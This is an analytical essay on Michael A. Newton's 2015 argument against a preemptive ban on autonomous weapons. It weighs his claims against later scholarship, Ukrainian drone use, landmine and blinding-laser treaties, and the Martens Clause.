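# Michael A. Newton on autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict

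## Michael Newton's career and the setting of his 2015 essay

Michael A. Newton is an American law professor and a former US Army lawyer who also worked on war crimes at the State Department. In *Back to the Future* (2015), a nineteen-page law journal essay, he argued that states should not ban autonomous weapons before anyone knows what they can do. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The rules on how armies may fight are known as the law of armed conflict or international humanitarian law, though Newton mostly uses the Latin *jus in bello*. He thinks that autonomous weapons, if engineers develop and test them properly, could help armies obey these rules better than they do now. His background probably explains much of this view. He spent more than twenty years in the Army, much of that time advising, teaching or prosecuting soldiers,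 and he writes about the law as something people have to apply amid "mind-numbing fatigue, adrenalin, and soul felt fear". Someone with that experience is likely to compare an autonomous weapon with an exhausted nineteen-year-old soldier rather than with an ideal commander.

### Career

Newton graduated from the military academy at West Point in 1984 and began as a tank officer in Colorado. The Army then put him through law school. According to *Michael A. Newton, JD*, the official biography from his short time on the U.S. Arctic Research Commission, he was chief of operational law at the Army's Special Forces Command during the 1991 Gulf War, advising on what troops may lawfully do in the field. He deployed to northern Iraq on a mission to help Kurdish civilians, and to Haiti, where he ran training in human rights and rules of engagement for a multinational force. According to his International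 Criminal Court biography, he handled over 500 cases as a military prosecutor between 1991 and 1995. He later taught at the Judge Advocate General's School, where the Army trains its lawyers, and also taught law at West Point.

From 1999 to 2002 he advised the State Department on war crimes, in two separate stints according to the court's biography and without a break according to the commission's. In those years he helped to negotiate the Elements of Crimes, which sets out what prosecutors at the International Criminal Court must prove for each offence. The 2015 essay discusses a drafting dispute from those talks over military necessity. He later helped to draft the statute of the Iraqi High Tribunal and advised its judges from 2006. That job ended in 2007 according to the court, 2008 according to the commission, and 2009 according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Michael Newton nominated by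 the United States* (2018). In 2018 he worked on the appeal of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, a case about a commander's responsibility for his troops.

Newton is Professor of the Practice of Law at Vanderbilt University. Vanderbilt Law School's *Faculty News* was still covering his talks in 2025. He edited a 2019 book of commentary on the Law of War Manual, the Pentagon's statement of the rules for American forces.

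Newton knows how soldiers apply the law of armed conflict and how courts judge them afterwards. His background gives him no special authority on what sensors and software can do, though the hopeful half of his 2015 essay depends heavily on their capabilities.

### Four rules of the law of armed conflict

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians. A patrol that comes under fire from a bus station may shoot back at the gunmen but not at the passengers. Newton calls distinction the "prime directive" of the law of armed conflict and says it has no exceptions.

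Proportionality covers civilians who are not the target of an attack. It forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. For example, a commander may not bring down an apartment block with forty families inside to kill one sniper on the roof. The test is what the commander could foresee when giving the order, so a strike that turns out badly may still have been lawful.

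Attackers must also take feasible precautions, meaning practicable steps to verify targets and reduce civilian harm. The main text is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that a target is military, to choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian losses, and to warn civilians of attacks that may affect them unless circumstances prevent a warning. For example, officers who plan to bomb an ammunition warehouse should check recent surveillance for signs of civilian workers and strike when the workers are at home.

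Military necessity allows the force needed to achieve a legitimate military aim, within the limits of the law. For example, engineers may blow up a bridge that enemy tanks are about to cross, but they may not burn the village next to it in revenge.

Much of this requires judgment. In Newton's reading of the law, what is feasible depends on how things look to a reasonable soldier at the time, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (the humanitarian body and guardian of the Geneva Conventions) asks commanders to decide in good faith on the information reasonably available to them. People understandably doubted that a computer could do this, and Newton himself writes that the required reasoning "seems almost unimaginable" in a programmed weapon. He answers that much of today's technology would have been just as hard to imagine in 1977.

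### What he already thought in 2010

Newton had worked out much of his view of the law before the campaign against "killer robots" began. In 2010 he spoke at a University of Denver conference on drones, and the conference's journal printed the lecture as *Flying into the Future* (2011). Drones then had remote pilots, but the University of Denver Sturm College of Law's *Agenda for the 42nd Annual Sutton Colloquium* (2010) listed the legality of "fully-autonomous drones" first among the subjects for his panel. It also listed manufacturers' liability and command responsibility, which is a commander's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by forces under his or her control.

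In the lecture, Newton placed command and control at the centre of the law of armed conflict. A commander's orders have the force of law for the troops, and the law limits violence through those orders. He pointed out that this idea arose independently in very different cultures and periods, which suggested to him that it is part of the nature of warfare and not just a legal technicality. On this account, the law grew out of military practice and the demands of military duty rather than the work of diplomats.

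He then turned to human rights law, which many scholars were applying to drone strikes. Newton rejected the idea that the law of armed conflict is just a branch of human rights law, and said that nobody should see human rights law as "the Pac-Man that ate IHL" (international humanitarian law). The distinction matters because a strike that is lawful under the law of armed conflict can be murder under human rights law. Outside war, a state normally has to justify a killing as a last resort to protect life. In war, Newton wrote in the 2015 essay, lethal force is lawful whenever it is reasonably necessary for a military objective, unless there is evidence of a prohibited purpose or an unlawful tactic.

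Newton made two other remarks in the lecture that foreshadow the later essay. He thought that the Martens Clause did little to change how the two bodies of law relate. The clause, a treaty provision dating from 1899, keeps people under the protection of the principles of humanity and the public conscience where no specific rule applies, and opponents of autonomous weapons would soon rely on it. He also stressed that individual leaders would authorise drone warfare, and that courts had by then shown that they could reach such leaders.

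His emphasis on command is slightly at odds with what he wrote five years later. If the law restrains violence through a commander's orders, a weapon that picks its own targets weakens that restraint. Newton acknowledges the difficulty at the start of the 2015 essay, where he grants that autonomous weapons might become so common and so uncontrollable that human decision-making no longer sets an outer limit to war. He doesn't treat this as a reason to stop developing them, and much of his disagreement with his critics is about whether he should.

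He was also doubtful about new treaties well before the essay. In January 2014 he joined a radio discussion of cyberwar hosted by Michael Scharf, the Case Western law dean, who later published the transcript (Scharf 2015, in *Talking Foreign Policy*). Newton said that the challenge for the law was the same one it had faced "since the invention of the crossbow". He thought it was very difficult to force the established law of war onto computer attacks, but he found the call for more laws "kind of quixotic" because earlier efforts had not dealt with the actors who mattered. He sounded more confident about the established law in the 2015 essay, where he wrote that its history gives reason to believe that it will adapt as needed.

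### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Newton's essay does not define autonomous weapons. Hughes (2020), in *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control*, gives the usual definition, describing autonomous weapon systems as able to "select and engage targets without human intervention". Because the weapon must select its own targets, the definition covers a gun that guards a perimeter by itself and fires at whatever its software classes as an enemy, but not a drone whose pilot watches a screen and chooses whom to hit, however far away the pilot sits.

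Without a definition, it is sometimes hard to tell what Newton is defending. He imagines a weapon that traces gunfire to its source and hits only the shooters, and another that tracks a named fugitive through the jungle. These would plausibly have to act alone. But he also imagines a system that calls off an attack when an eye scan shows the wrong person, and designers could also fit that safeguard to a drone with a human pilot. The benefit there comes from better identification, which a ban on autonomous weapons need not prevent.

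### The debate from 2012 to 2014

The public debate intensified in November 2012, when Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*, written with a clinic at Harvard Law School, and called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had tried to calm such fears earlier, but its assurance was limited in time and did not settle the matter. Newton quotes a 2009 planning document which promised that the decision to fire from an unmanned system would stay with a human operator "for a significant period into the future".

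Some of the quickest replies to Human Rights Watch came from military lawyers. In *Out of the Loop*, an article that Newton cites, Michael Schmitt and Thurnher called the report a "scathing critique" and credited it with starting an important debate over whether armies may lawfully take humans "out of the loop" when deciding to attack. Schmitt, who headed the international law department at the US Naval War College, also wrote his own response. According to the Harvard National Security Journal's *The Future of Drone Warfare*, he objected that the report blurred two kinds of prohibition. The law bans some weapons outright, such as poison gas, and also bans unlawful uses of lawful weapons, such as firing a rifle at a civilian. If an autonomous weapon is more like the rifle, the possibility of misuse doesn't make the weapon itself illegal. Newton takes a similar position, endorsing the view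 that such weapons are "not inherently unlawful or unethical".

In April 2013 the campaign gained support inside the United Nations when Christof Heyns, the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, recommended a moratorium. Under it, states would halt at least the testing, production, transfer and deployment of what he called lethal autonomous robotics until they had agreed on an international framework. Newton tends to conflate this proposal with the demand for a permanent ban, but some of his arguments against a ban are weaker against a moratorium.

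States first formally discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014, at an expert meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. The UN Secretary-General asked whether it could ever be "morally acceptable" to delegate decisions about lethal force to such systems. The Red Cross told the meeting of "a deep sense of discomfort" with any weapon that puts the use of force beyond human control. According to *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict*, an article that covers the same discussions, there was also some recognition that many of these problems would arise only at some uncertain point in the future. Newton was writing in a debate about machines that for the most part had not been built, and neither side could point to a record of how they behaved in war.

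### The symposium and the essay

Newton wrote his essay for a symposium at Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland on 5 September 2014. Mehlman and Vallejo's *Introduction* (2015) says that the organisers wanted contrasting views on four emerging technologies: autonomous weapons, cyber warfare, military genomics and non-lethal weapons. The first panel was titled "Autonomous Robotic Weapons", according to the video catalogue entry, Case Western Reserve University School of Law's *International Regulation of Emerging Military Technologies* (2014). Shannon French, a philosopher who writes on military ethics, moderated the panel, and Newton's fellow panellists were Heather Roff and Gregory Noone.

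The three papers approach the subject differently. Noone, writing with Diana Noone, proposed new ways to frame the debate. Roff's paper in the *Case Western Reserve Journal of International Law*, Volume 47, Issue 1 (2015), is titled "Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Jus Ad Bellum Proportionality". *Jus ad bellum* is the law on when a state may go to war, and its proportionality test weighs the harm of a whole war against its justification. The battlefield rule of proportionality is a different test. Newton hardly discusses whether a war is justified and instead asks how well its participants follow the rules.

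His essay has six parts. After the introduction, he uses history in the second part to argue that the law of armed conflict has usually adjusted to new weapons once armies had them, and that few advance bans have succeeded. In the third, he argues that the Martens Clause cannot be the basis for a ban. In the fourth, he concedes that much of the law relies on human judgment, then describes the drawbacks of a ban, including the risk that less scrupulous states and armed groups would ignore it. The fifth covers three possible benefits of the weapons, which are better distinction, stronger deterrence of individual offenders, and less destructive fighting in cities. He concludes briefly with a call for research aimed at those goals. The argument against a ban takes up most of the essay, while the benefits get about two pages of detail, nearly all of it phrased with "might" and "could". Newton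 also makes the benefits conditional on engineers overcoming the technical barriers to the complex decisions the law demands. He offers no evidence that they can, and little existed in 2015.

### Since 2015

No later article, book or talk by Newton on autonomous weapons, or on military AI more broadly, has been found. The Federalist Society, an American association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, lists his appearances at its events up to 2025. They deal with international courts, atrocities in Russia's war against Ukraine, and the work of military lawyers. He may well have changed his mind about some of what he wrote in 2015, or become surer of it, but he has not said so in print, and the essay remains his only lengthy statement of a position on these weapons.

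## Whether the existing law of war can govern autonomous weapons

Newton claims that the existing rules of war already apply to any new weapon, because they are standards that "automatically expand to suit any new form of warfare". He also claims that the law will change once autonomous weapons are in use, as it has before, and he never separates the two claims. Both could be true, but they lead to different advice. States only need to enforce the present rules if those are enough, but if the law still has to adapt, some weapons will arrive before there are rules that fit them, and people will die in the meantime.

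### Hiroshima and the bombing of cities

Newton's best support for the first claim is *Shimoda v. The State*, a 1963 Tokyo District Court judgment on the atomic attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. No treaty in 1945 mentioned atomic weapons. The court accepted that a new weapon is lawful as long as international law does not prohibit it, but held that a prohibition need not name the weapon, because judges can infer one by analogy from existing rules, or from the principles behind them. The court found the attacks unlawful and discounted the argument that they had shortened the war and saved hundreds of thousands of lives.

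So the old rules applied to a weapon their drafters had never imagined. An autonomous drone differs much less from earlier weapons than the atomic bomb did, since it kills with ordinary explosives or bullets. But the judgment came eighteen years after the bombs fell, and the survivors who sued won no compensation. Newton's opponents could also use the court's reasoning. If one court can find the atomic attacks unlawful from general principles, another could in theory find autonomous weapons unlawful in the same way.

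He bases the second claim on Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. In the Second World War, air forces bombed entire cities. Article 51 forbids an attacker to treat a city with several separate military targets as one large target. A commander who wants to hit a rail yard, a barracks and a tank factory in the same town must assess each one separately, including how many civilians each attack is likely to kill. The law did respond to experience, as Newton says, but only thirty-two years after the war ended.

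This second claim is a concession that present law may be inadequate, at least in its details. Newton could reply that the principle already existed and that Article 51 only spelled it out. The Red Cross commentary he quotes gives this reply some support, explaining that the drafters wanted to mention carpet bombing even though a general ban on indiscriminate attacks already covered it. But that general ban is in the same article, so it also dates from 1977. The detail also mattered, because a broad duty to spare civilians had not prevented attacks that targeted whole cities.

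Newton expects legal debates to follow new capabilities "in short order as night follows day". Debates on autonomous weapons did follow, with more than a decade of talks in Geneva. One result of the recent meetings is an agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, as Lundgren and Wood (2026) note in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

Autonomous weapons have developed faster than the law. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed a nineteen-year-old student and two other civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it was close, its software picked the exact target, most likely the propane tanks that its makers had trained it to recognise, but the drone hit a wall instead.

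Present law covers this case. A petrol station is a civilian object unless it contributes to military action, and attacking a civilian one is unlawful whether a pilot or a chip steers the drone over the last hundred metres. Kramer reports that Russia has aimed its test drones at petrol pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres. Unless the station was serving the Ukrainian army, the people who chose it as a target broke the rule of distinction before the drone took off. The case is good evidence for Newton's first claim. A new rule requiring a human to confirm the final target might, at most, have given a pilot the chance to see a young woman running and turn the drone away.

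### A duty to do everything feasible

How the rules work is less clear when the attacker means to obey them. Newton lists several duties that depend on circumstances. Armies owe medical care to people in their custody "to the fullest extent practicable", other duties apply "whenever possible", and an attacker must do "everything feasible" to verify a target. The Red Cross calls this a "fairly broad margin of judgment". An autonomous weapon doesn't have a reasonable soldier's point of view from which to judge what is feasible, so either the commander must make that judgment at launch or the software must imitate it later.

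An officer might launch an autonomous munition at a supply depot 150 kilometres away after her latest images show army trucks and no civilians. Forty minutes later, a bus full of families could pull in to shelter from the rain. A pilot watching a video feed would have to call off or delay the attack if the harm to the families now looked excessive. If the officer has no link to the weapon, she can't do that, and whether the attack stops depends on whether the weapon's makers built it to recognize buses.

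Strikes at this distance are now routine. Janes (2026) reported that Ukrainian forces had used more than 10,000 Hornet munitions, which have a range of over 200 kilometres, against targets inside Russia in the three months to September 2026. Most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting, but an operator may still have been watching some of them, so the figure is not a count of autonomous attacks.

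Newton cites inventions that nobody foresaw in 1977, such as the internet and the smartphone. They show that our failure to imagine a technology is a poor guide to whether engineers will build it, but not that engineers will build this one. His examples also all move information, and none of them has to judge whether eight probable civilian deaths are too many for one command post.

Newton hopes for machines that reason "free from passions, prejudices, or external pressures" and that share information instantly between units that speak different languages. Such machines would very likely be free from passions such as the desire for revenge. It is less certain that they would be free from prejudice, because software trained on labelled images can learn the labellers' mistakes about who looks like a fighter.

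### Wood's answer

Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, offers a better reply to the difficulty, one that doesn't depend on progress. Wood argues that critics misread the rule. Distinction binds the people who attack, and the law has never required a rifle or an artillery shell to tell a soldier from a civilian. A commander has to know what a weapon is likely to do in a given place, and must not use it there if the result would be unlawful. On this view, a machine that is bad at telling soldiers from civilians is like a bomb with a large blast, lawful to use in some places and not in others.

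Wood tests the idea on an invented case. An enemy command centre in a city, next door to an office building, usually has five to ten civilian staff inside. The target is so important that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which would kill everyone in the command centre, or send in an armed quadcopter that recognises uniforms very reliably and weapons less reliably. The quadcopter would probably shoot three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that the attacker must use the quadcopter, since the law requires feasible steps to minimise civilian deaths.

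Many people will object that the bomb kills the cleaner because she is near the target, while the quadcopter picks her out and shoots her. Wood replies that a machine is not an agent and cannot attack anyone in the legal sense. The only attack is the officer's, and the officer directed it at the command centre in both cases. That seems right for one building full of soldiers, but less convincing as the area grows. If the officer releases the same quadcopter over a district, there is no command centre to target. The attack is then directed at whoever the software selects, so its mistakes about mops look much more like attacks on civilians.

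The argument also depends on the officer knowing the weapon's error rate, which can change greatly from one environment to another. In the podcast *AI Targeting Systems Are Coming—But Not as Fast as You Think* (Klonick, Feldstein and Patja, 2026), Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described what the US military found while developing Maven, its software for finding and processing targets. Models with a 70% success rate in dusty terrain like Afghanistan's fell to less than 30% in densely forested places like the Philippines. An officer who relied on the Afghanistan figure in the Philippines would greatly overestimate the model's reliability.

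Wood accepts that less predictable weapons will have fewer lawful uses. The present law can handle this in principle, but only if armies measure performance in each new setting and act on what they find. The Iran war gives little reason to expect that they will. American forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days with Maven's help, about 340 a day. Feldstein said it was still unclear whether they had struck the right targets, and he doubted that anyone does much vetting of the raw intelligence fed into such systems. Maven is not an autonomous weapon, because people authorise the strikes it helps to plan. An autonomous weapon would have the same trouble with unfamiliar terrain and bad data, but nobody would be there to stop it.

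### The three benefits

Newton goes further than Wood because he hopes the machine will do much of the distinguishing between civilians and lawful targets. The first benefit he describes is a weapon that can strike a terrorist hiding among human shields without excessive harm to the people around him. Such a weapon must identify the terrorist and hit only him.

The evidence from Ukraine is mostly about whether drones hit the targets people choose. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by a Washington research institute, AI navigation raised the share of drones that successfully engage their targets from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The software keeps the drone on course when jamming cuts the pilot's signal, so a crew often needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Fewer stray drones should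 make people living nearby safer. But in CSIS's account humans still made the engagement decisions, so these rates are little evidence of whether a machine can tell a fighter from his hostages.

Newton also sees a benefit in cities, where bombs and missiles cannot root out insurgents who live among civilians, and street fighting endangers many more people. He imagines weapons that a commander would activate only at certain times and in certain areas, and that would strike insurgents but not civilians. He admits that this "seems fanciful at present".

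Insurgents rarely wear uniforms, so a weapon usually can't identify them by their clothes. For such wars, Wood suggests a cautious rule of treating everyone as a civilian until they do something hostile, such as pointing a gun at friendly troops. A machine could wait longer than a frightened soldier before firing, because losing it costs only money. This advantage is probably the most plausible part of Newton's hopes for autonomous weapons in cities. But Wood concedes that a lookout, or a man directing mortar fire by mobile phone, is very hard to recognise. A weapon following the rule would not attack these people, and commanders who are losing men to mortars would be tempted to loosen its settings.

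The remaining benefit is deterrence. Leaders of armed groups often operate where no court or police force can reach them, but some might behave better if they believed an autonomous weapon could. Newton's example is Joseph Kony, who leads the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group from Uganda notorious for abducting children. A weapon that combined biometric data with DNA analysis in the field could in theory find Kony in the jungle, and a "tireless machine" would keep looking until it had immobilised or killed him.

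Almost everyone a system searching for Kony scans will be someone else. In an illustration with invented figures, a system scans 200,000 people, one of whom is the wanted man. It has a 95% chance of recognising him and wrongly matches one innocent person in 10,000. It would therefore produce about 20 false alerts (199,999 ÷ 10,000) and, on average, 0.95 of a correct one, so under 5% of its alerts would be right. A weapon that fired on every alert would kill around 20 innocent people in order to kill the wanted man. Odds of about twenty to one against a correct match leave a great deal of doubt, and Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

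The scanner's alerts become much more reliable if someone narrows the search first. Suppose informants place the man in a camp of 200 people. The same scanner would then produce only 0.02 false alerts on average, and about 98% of its alerts would be right. A second test, such as DNA, would also help if its errors were independent of the first test's, but a machine would have to get very close to someone to take his DNA. So biometrics could work well as a final check on a man people have already found, which is close to Newton's other suggestion of an eye scan that cancels an attack on the wrong person. They work badly for finding one man in a large population, which is the task in the Kony example.

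### Surrender

Newton's example of the tireless machine leaves out surrender. The law of war allows armies to attack a fighter because he is fighting, not to punish him for past acts, so the machine would have to stop if Kony dropped his rifle and raised his hands.

Wood thinks that machines can recognise surrender more easily than critics suppose. The law protects someone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", so an attacker does not have to infer unexpressed intentions. Raised hands and a white flag are visible patterns, and Wood writes that some autonomous systems can already recognise such signals. Wounded soldiers are harder to recognise. The law protects those who "should be recognized" as unable to fight, and what an attacker should recognise depends on the information reasonably available. An infantryman clearing a trench can see that the man in front of him has passed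 out, while the pilot of a fast jet cannot, so the two are judged differently under the law.

A quadcopter hovering a few metres above a trench seems much more comparable to an infantryman than to a pilot. If it can't recognise an unconscious man, this may be because its camera is cheap. Wood's approach would limit where an army could use such a weapon, but it gives the army little reason to buy a better one, since it requires less of a weapon with poorer sensors.

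Autonomous weapons have been cruder in actual use. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report about a test near Bakhmut in Ukraine two years earlier. A crew sent ten quadcopters towards the front line with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and the quadcopters killed two Russian soldiers. Under those instructions, trying to surrender would not have protected the soldiers.

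Newton could fairly say that he never defended such a weapon, because he claims benefits only for weapons that are "fully vetted and field-tested". Lundgren and Wood write that a system which keeps learning in use, and may alter its own program, almost certainly cannot go through the testing that armies need before fielding it. Newton's condition therefore rules out such systems, although he also wants weapons that adjust their tactics almost instantly. A weapon with fixed software can still respond to changing events, but only in ways that its testers had some chance to examine. The phrase "field-tested" is also troubling because the Russian drone at Zaporizhzhia was itself experimental.

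### Weapons that never hold back

In *Programmed to Obey* (2025), Shany and Shereshevsky, two Israeli law professors, accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons may follow the law better than soldiers do, but they still object to them. They start from a point Newton also stresses, that the law of armed conflict is permissive. It limits killing but never requires anyone to kill.

Shany and Shereshevsky borrow an example from the philosopher Michael Walzer. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but chose not to. Shany and Shereshevsky fear that autonomous weapons would remove this choice, and that armies would end up always using all the force the law allows against every lawful target. Newton welcomes tireless machines very similar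 to the ones they fear.

One objection is that human feelings also lead soldiers to kill civilians, out of rage or fear. Shany and Shereshevsky answer that their case rests on choice, not compassion. A person could still do otherwise, for any reason or none, so nobody's death is settled in advance. This is less persuasive than the Orwell story, because the man with the trousers presumably cares more about his chance of being spared than about whether it comes from free will. Shany and Shereshevsky admit that their argument would weaken if engineers built restraint into the weapons, though they see few signs that states plan to. A commander could also set narrower limits than the law requires, but the Bakhmut test suggests that armies under pressure may do the reverse.

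Much of the killing in war already leaves no room for such a moment. Gunners shelling a line of trees, for example, never see the people they are firing at. The pilots of small attack drones often see the person they are about to kill, so the argument is strongest against replacing them with autonomous weapons.

Shany and Shereshevsky do not really contradict Wood on existing law. They find it difficult to say that it prohibits these weapons without a specific agreement. But they think general principles could support a requirement of human control, and that human rights law offers a firmer basis for one. Newton would probably object to relying on human rights law, given his objections in 2010 to it absorbing the law of war.

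Shany and Shereshevsky also allow that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh their objection. The answer therefore depends partly on how many lives would be saved, and whose. The gains Newton hopes for would go mainly to civilians, while the mercy they want to preserve goes mainly to enemy soldiers. If autonomous weapons did save many civilians, it would be hard to reject them for the sake of the occasional soldier whom someone like Orwell would spare.

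## Whether a ban in advance would be justified and would work

Newton argues against a preemptive ban (a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons before they are in general use) on four grounds. He says that existing law offers no basis for such a ban, that total bans have not by themselves changed what states do, that anyone who ignored a ban would gain an advantage over those who obeyed it, and that a ban would give up weapons that might have spared civilians. His argument about violators gaining an advantage is the hardest to answer, and recent events have strengthened it. His argument about the legal basis matters much less, because states can ban a weapon by treaty whenever they agree to.

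### The Martens Clause

The Martens Clause began as a compromise to break a deadlock at the 1899 peace conference in The Hague. The great powers wanted a treaty on the rights and duties of occupying armies, but smaller countries thought the proposed rules gave civilians too little protection. Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat, suggested that people the treaty did not cover would keep the protection of international law derived from custom, "the laws of humanity" and "the requirements of the ...". A villager who took up arms against an occupier could then claim some protection even if no article mentioned people like him.

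Later treaties repeat the Martens clause, and the CCW, the convention behind the Geneva talks, has it in its preamble. Newton points out that a preamble isn't binding. He quotes the jurist Antonio Cassese, who called the clause one of the "legal myths of the international community". He also finds no diplomatic history or state practice since 1899 that could support a broad ban on autonomous weapons. Martens wanted to settle a quarrel about occupation, so Newton thinks it would be "unprecedented and unwarranted" to use his clause to outlaw a whole class of technology.

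In *Heed the Call* (2018), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, Human Rights Watch argues that the clause's role has grown since then. Additional Protocol I put it among the general principles of a binding treaty in 1977, and the Red Cross commentary explains that it should apply whatever technology comes later. Human Rights Watch argues that fully autonomous weapons fail both of the clause's tests. They would offend the principles of humanity because a machine has no compassion and cannot appreciate the value of the life it takes, and the public conscience because most people surveyed oppose them, as do many scientists and religious leaders. By July 2018, 26 states supported a preemptive ban and more than 100 wanted a legally binding instrument of some kind.

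How much this proves depends on what the clause does, and Human Rights Watch sets out three readings. Under the narrowest, the clause is only a reminder that custom still applies where no treaty covers the matter. Under the broadest, humanity and public conscience are legal standards in their own right, so a weapon that violates either is unlawful. Cassese took a middle position, that judges should use humanity and public conscience to interpret doubtful rules. A ban follows directly only from the broadest reading, and the evidence of public conscience is not very firm. In a 2016 survey experiment, *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans' opposition to autonomous weapons fell when he described the weapons as better at protecting American troops.

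Newton is probably right that the clause doesn't outlaw these weapons by itself. But Human Rights Watch doesn't need it to, because it asks states to negotiate a new treaty, and they need no earlier law to justify one. The clause gives states a reason to act, much as public disgust at poison gas did.

### Crossbows, landmines and lasers

Newton writes that no total ban has ever, by itself, been "wholly effective" in changing what states do. That claim is almost impossible to refute, because a ban that prevented nine in ten attacks would still not be wholly effective.

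Newton's medieval example is the crossbow, which the Second Lateran Council tried to ban in 1139. He writes that the effort lapsed once firearms made it pointless, but the ban had failed long before that. A crossbow bolt killed Richard I of England in 1199, and European armies went on using crossbows for centuries. The ban's failure supports Newton's general point, but the crossbow is a poor precedent for a preemptive ban because it was already common when the council condemned it. The ban also covered only use against Christians, and nobody inspected armouries to enforce it.

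The 1899 declaration against dropping explosives from balloons would be a better example for Newton, but he doesn't use it. Delegates agreed to that five-year ban before powered aircraft existed. By the First World War the major powers were no longer bound by such a ban, and their aircraft bombed cities.

Newton relies more on the 1997 Ottawa treaty, which bans antipersonnel landmines. He refers to the "minimal decline in landmine use worldwide" over two decades, but "minimal" is hard to defend. His footnote cites a 2014 announcement in which the International Campaign to Ban Landmines reported that casualties had fallen to their lowest level since tracking began in 1999. The campaign's yearly survey, *Landmine Monitor*, counted 3,308 people killed or injured in 2013. Casualties are not a direct measure of use, since old mines kill for decades and clearance teams can reduce deaths while armies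 keep laying new ones. Still, by 2014 the monitors were finding new use by only a few governments' forces, including those of Syria and Myanmar, neither of which had joined the treaty. Members have also destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines.

*Landmine Monitor* counted 6,279 casualties in 2024, nearly twice the 2013 total. The 2024 count includes victims of improvised mines and other explosives left behind by war. Myanmar and Syria had the most casualties. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty, and all five withdrawals had taken effect by late February 2026. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty doesn't provide for suspension and delays any withdrawal by a state at war until the war ends.

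All five countries that withdrew border Russia, which never joined and has laid mines across Ukraine. They left once they no longer felt as safe as they had when they accepted the ban. Their withdrawal strongly supports Newton's argument, although about 160 states remain in the treaty. The ban appears to have changed what many armies did for a quarter of a century before failing where the threat was greatest.

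The ban on blinding lasers is a harder case for Newton's argument. In October 1995, CCW states prohibited the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese company was already offering one for sale, and the Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that same autumn, but no army had made such weapons a normal part of war, and thirty years later they still aren't. Newton writes that the "consistent pattern" of history is for law to follow new weapons rather than ban them in advance, but he doesn't mention this ban, even though it belongs to the same convention whose talks he discusses. According to Human Rights Watch, the negotiations also show the Martens Clause influencing disarmament law, so there was some diplomatic history of the kind he says is missing.

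The 1995 ban on blinding lasers shows that a preemptive ban can work, but it is weak evidence that a ban on autonomous weapons would, because it is only one case, and an easy one. Armies gave up little, since they could still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and a soldier with a rifle can already stop an enemy without blinding him. The drafters could also describe the banned weapon in a sentence. Autonomy, by contrast, is a feature that engineers can add to almost any weapon, and armies want it much more than they wanted blinding lasers.

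### If some states cheat

Newton fears that a ban might do little more than encourage research by states and armed groups that put military advantage above the law. He sees "little precedent" for complete adherence. But nobody expects complete adherence to any other part of the law of armed conflict. Armies break the rule of distinction in most wars, yet Newton calls it the "prime directive". If imperfect compliance were enough reason to reject a ban, it would also be enough reason to reject the body of law he is defending.

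One reason to treat weapons bans differently is that an army without a decisive weapon may lose the war, whereas refusing to shoot civilians seldom loses a battle. Suppose Estonia gives up autonomous drones under a treaty and Russia doesn't. When jamming cuts the radio links, a Russian drone can look for another target, while an Estonian one whose pilot hasn't yet chosen a target is useless. Estonia would then lose more soldiers because of the ban, and would probably leave the treaty, as it left the landmine treaty.

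How serious this is depends on the size of the advantage. The largest gains measured in Ukraine came from software that keeps a drone on course to a target a person has already chosen, and a ban on autonomous target selection could still permit that software. A treaty can also let states respond in kind to cheating. Many states that joined the 1925 ban on chemical weapons reserved the right to use gas against an enemy that used it first. In the Second World War the armies in Europe held large stocks of gas and almost never used it in battle. But a state can retaliate only if it has the weapon ready, so a treaty with a similar exception for autonomous weapons would have to ban their use but not their development.

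Verification is a harder problem. An inspector can count missile silos, but a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may look identical and differ only in their software, which a crew can change in minutes. The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman made a similar argument in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), where they expected autonomy to arrive in small steps, so no obvious line would separate a permitted weapon from a banned one. Newton cites a shorter newspaper article in which they make the case.

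Anderson and Waxman conclude, like Newton, that a ban would be hard to enforce and would lead to more deaths. They are more specific about the alternative: the United States and its allies should develop standards for designing and using the weapons, publish as much as they can, and persuade other countries to adopt them. This would give armies guidance while the technology changes. The weakness of the proposal is that an army that ignores a treaty is unlikely to follow another country's standards any more faithfully.

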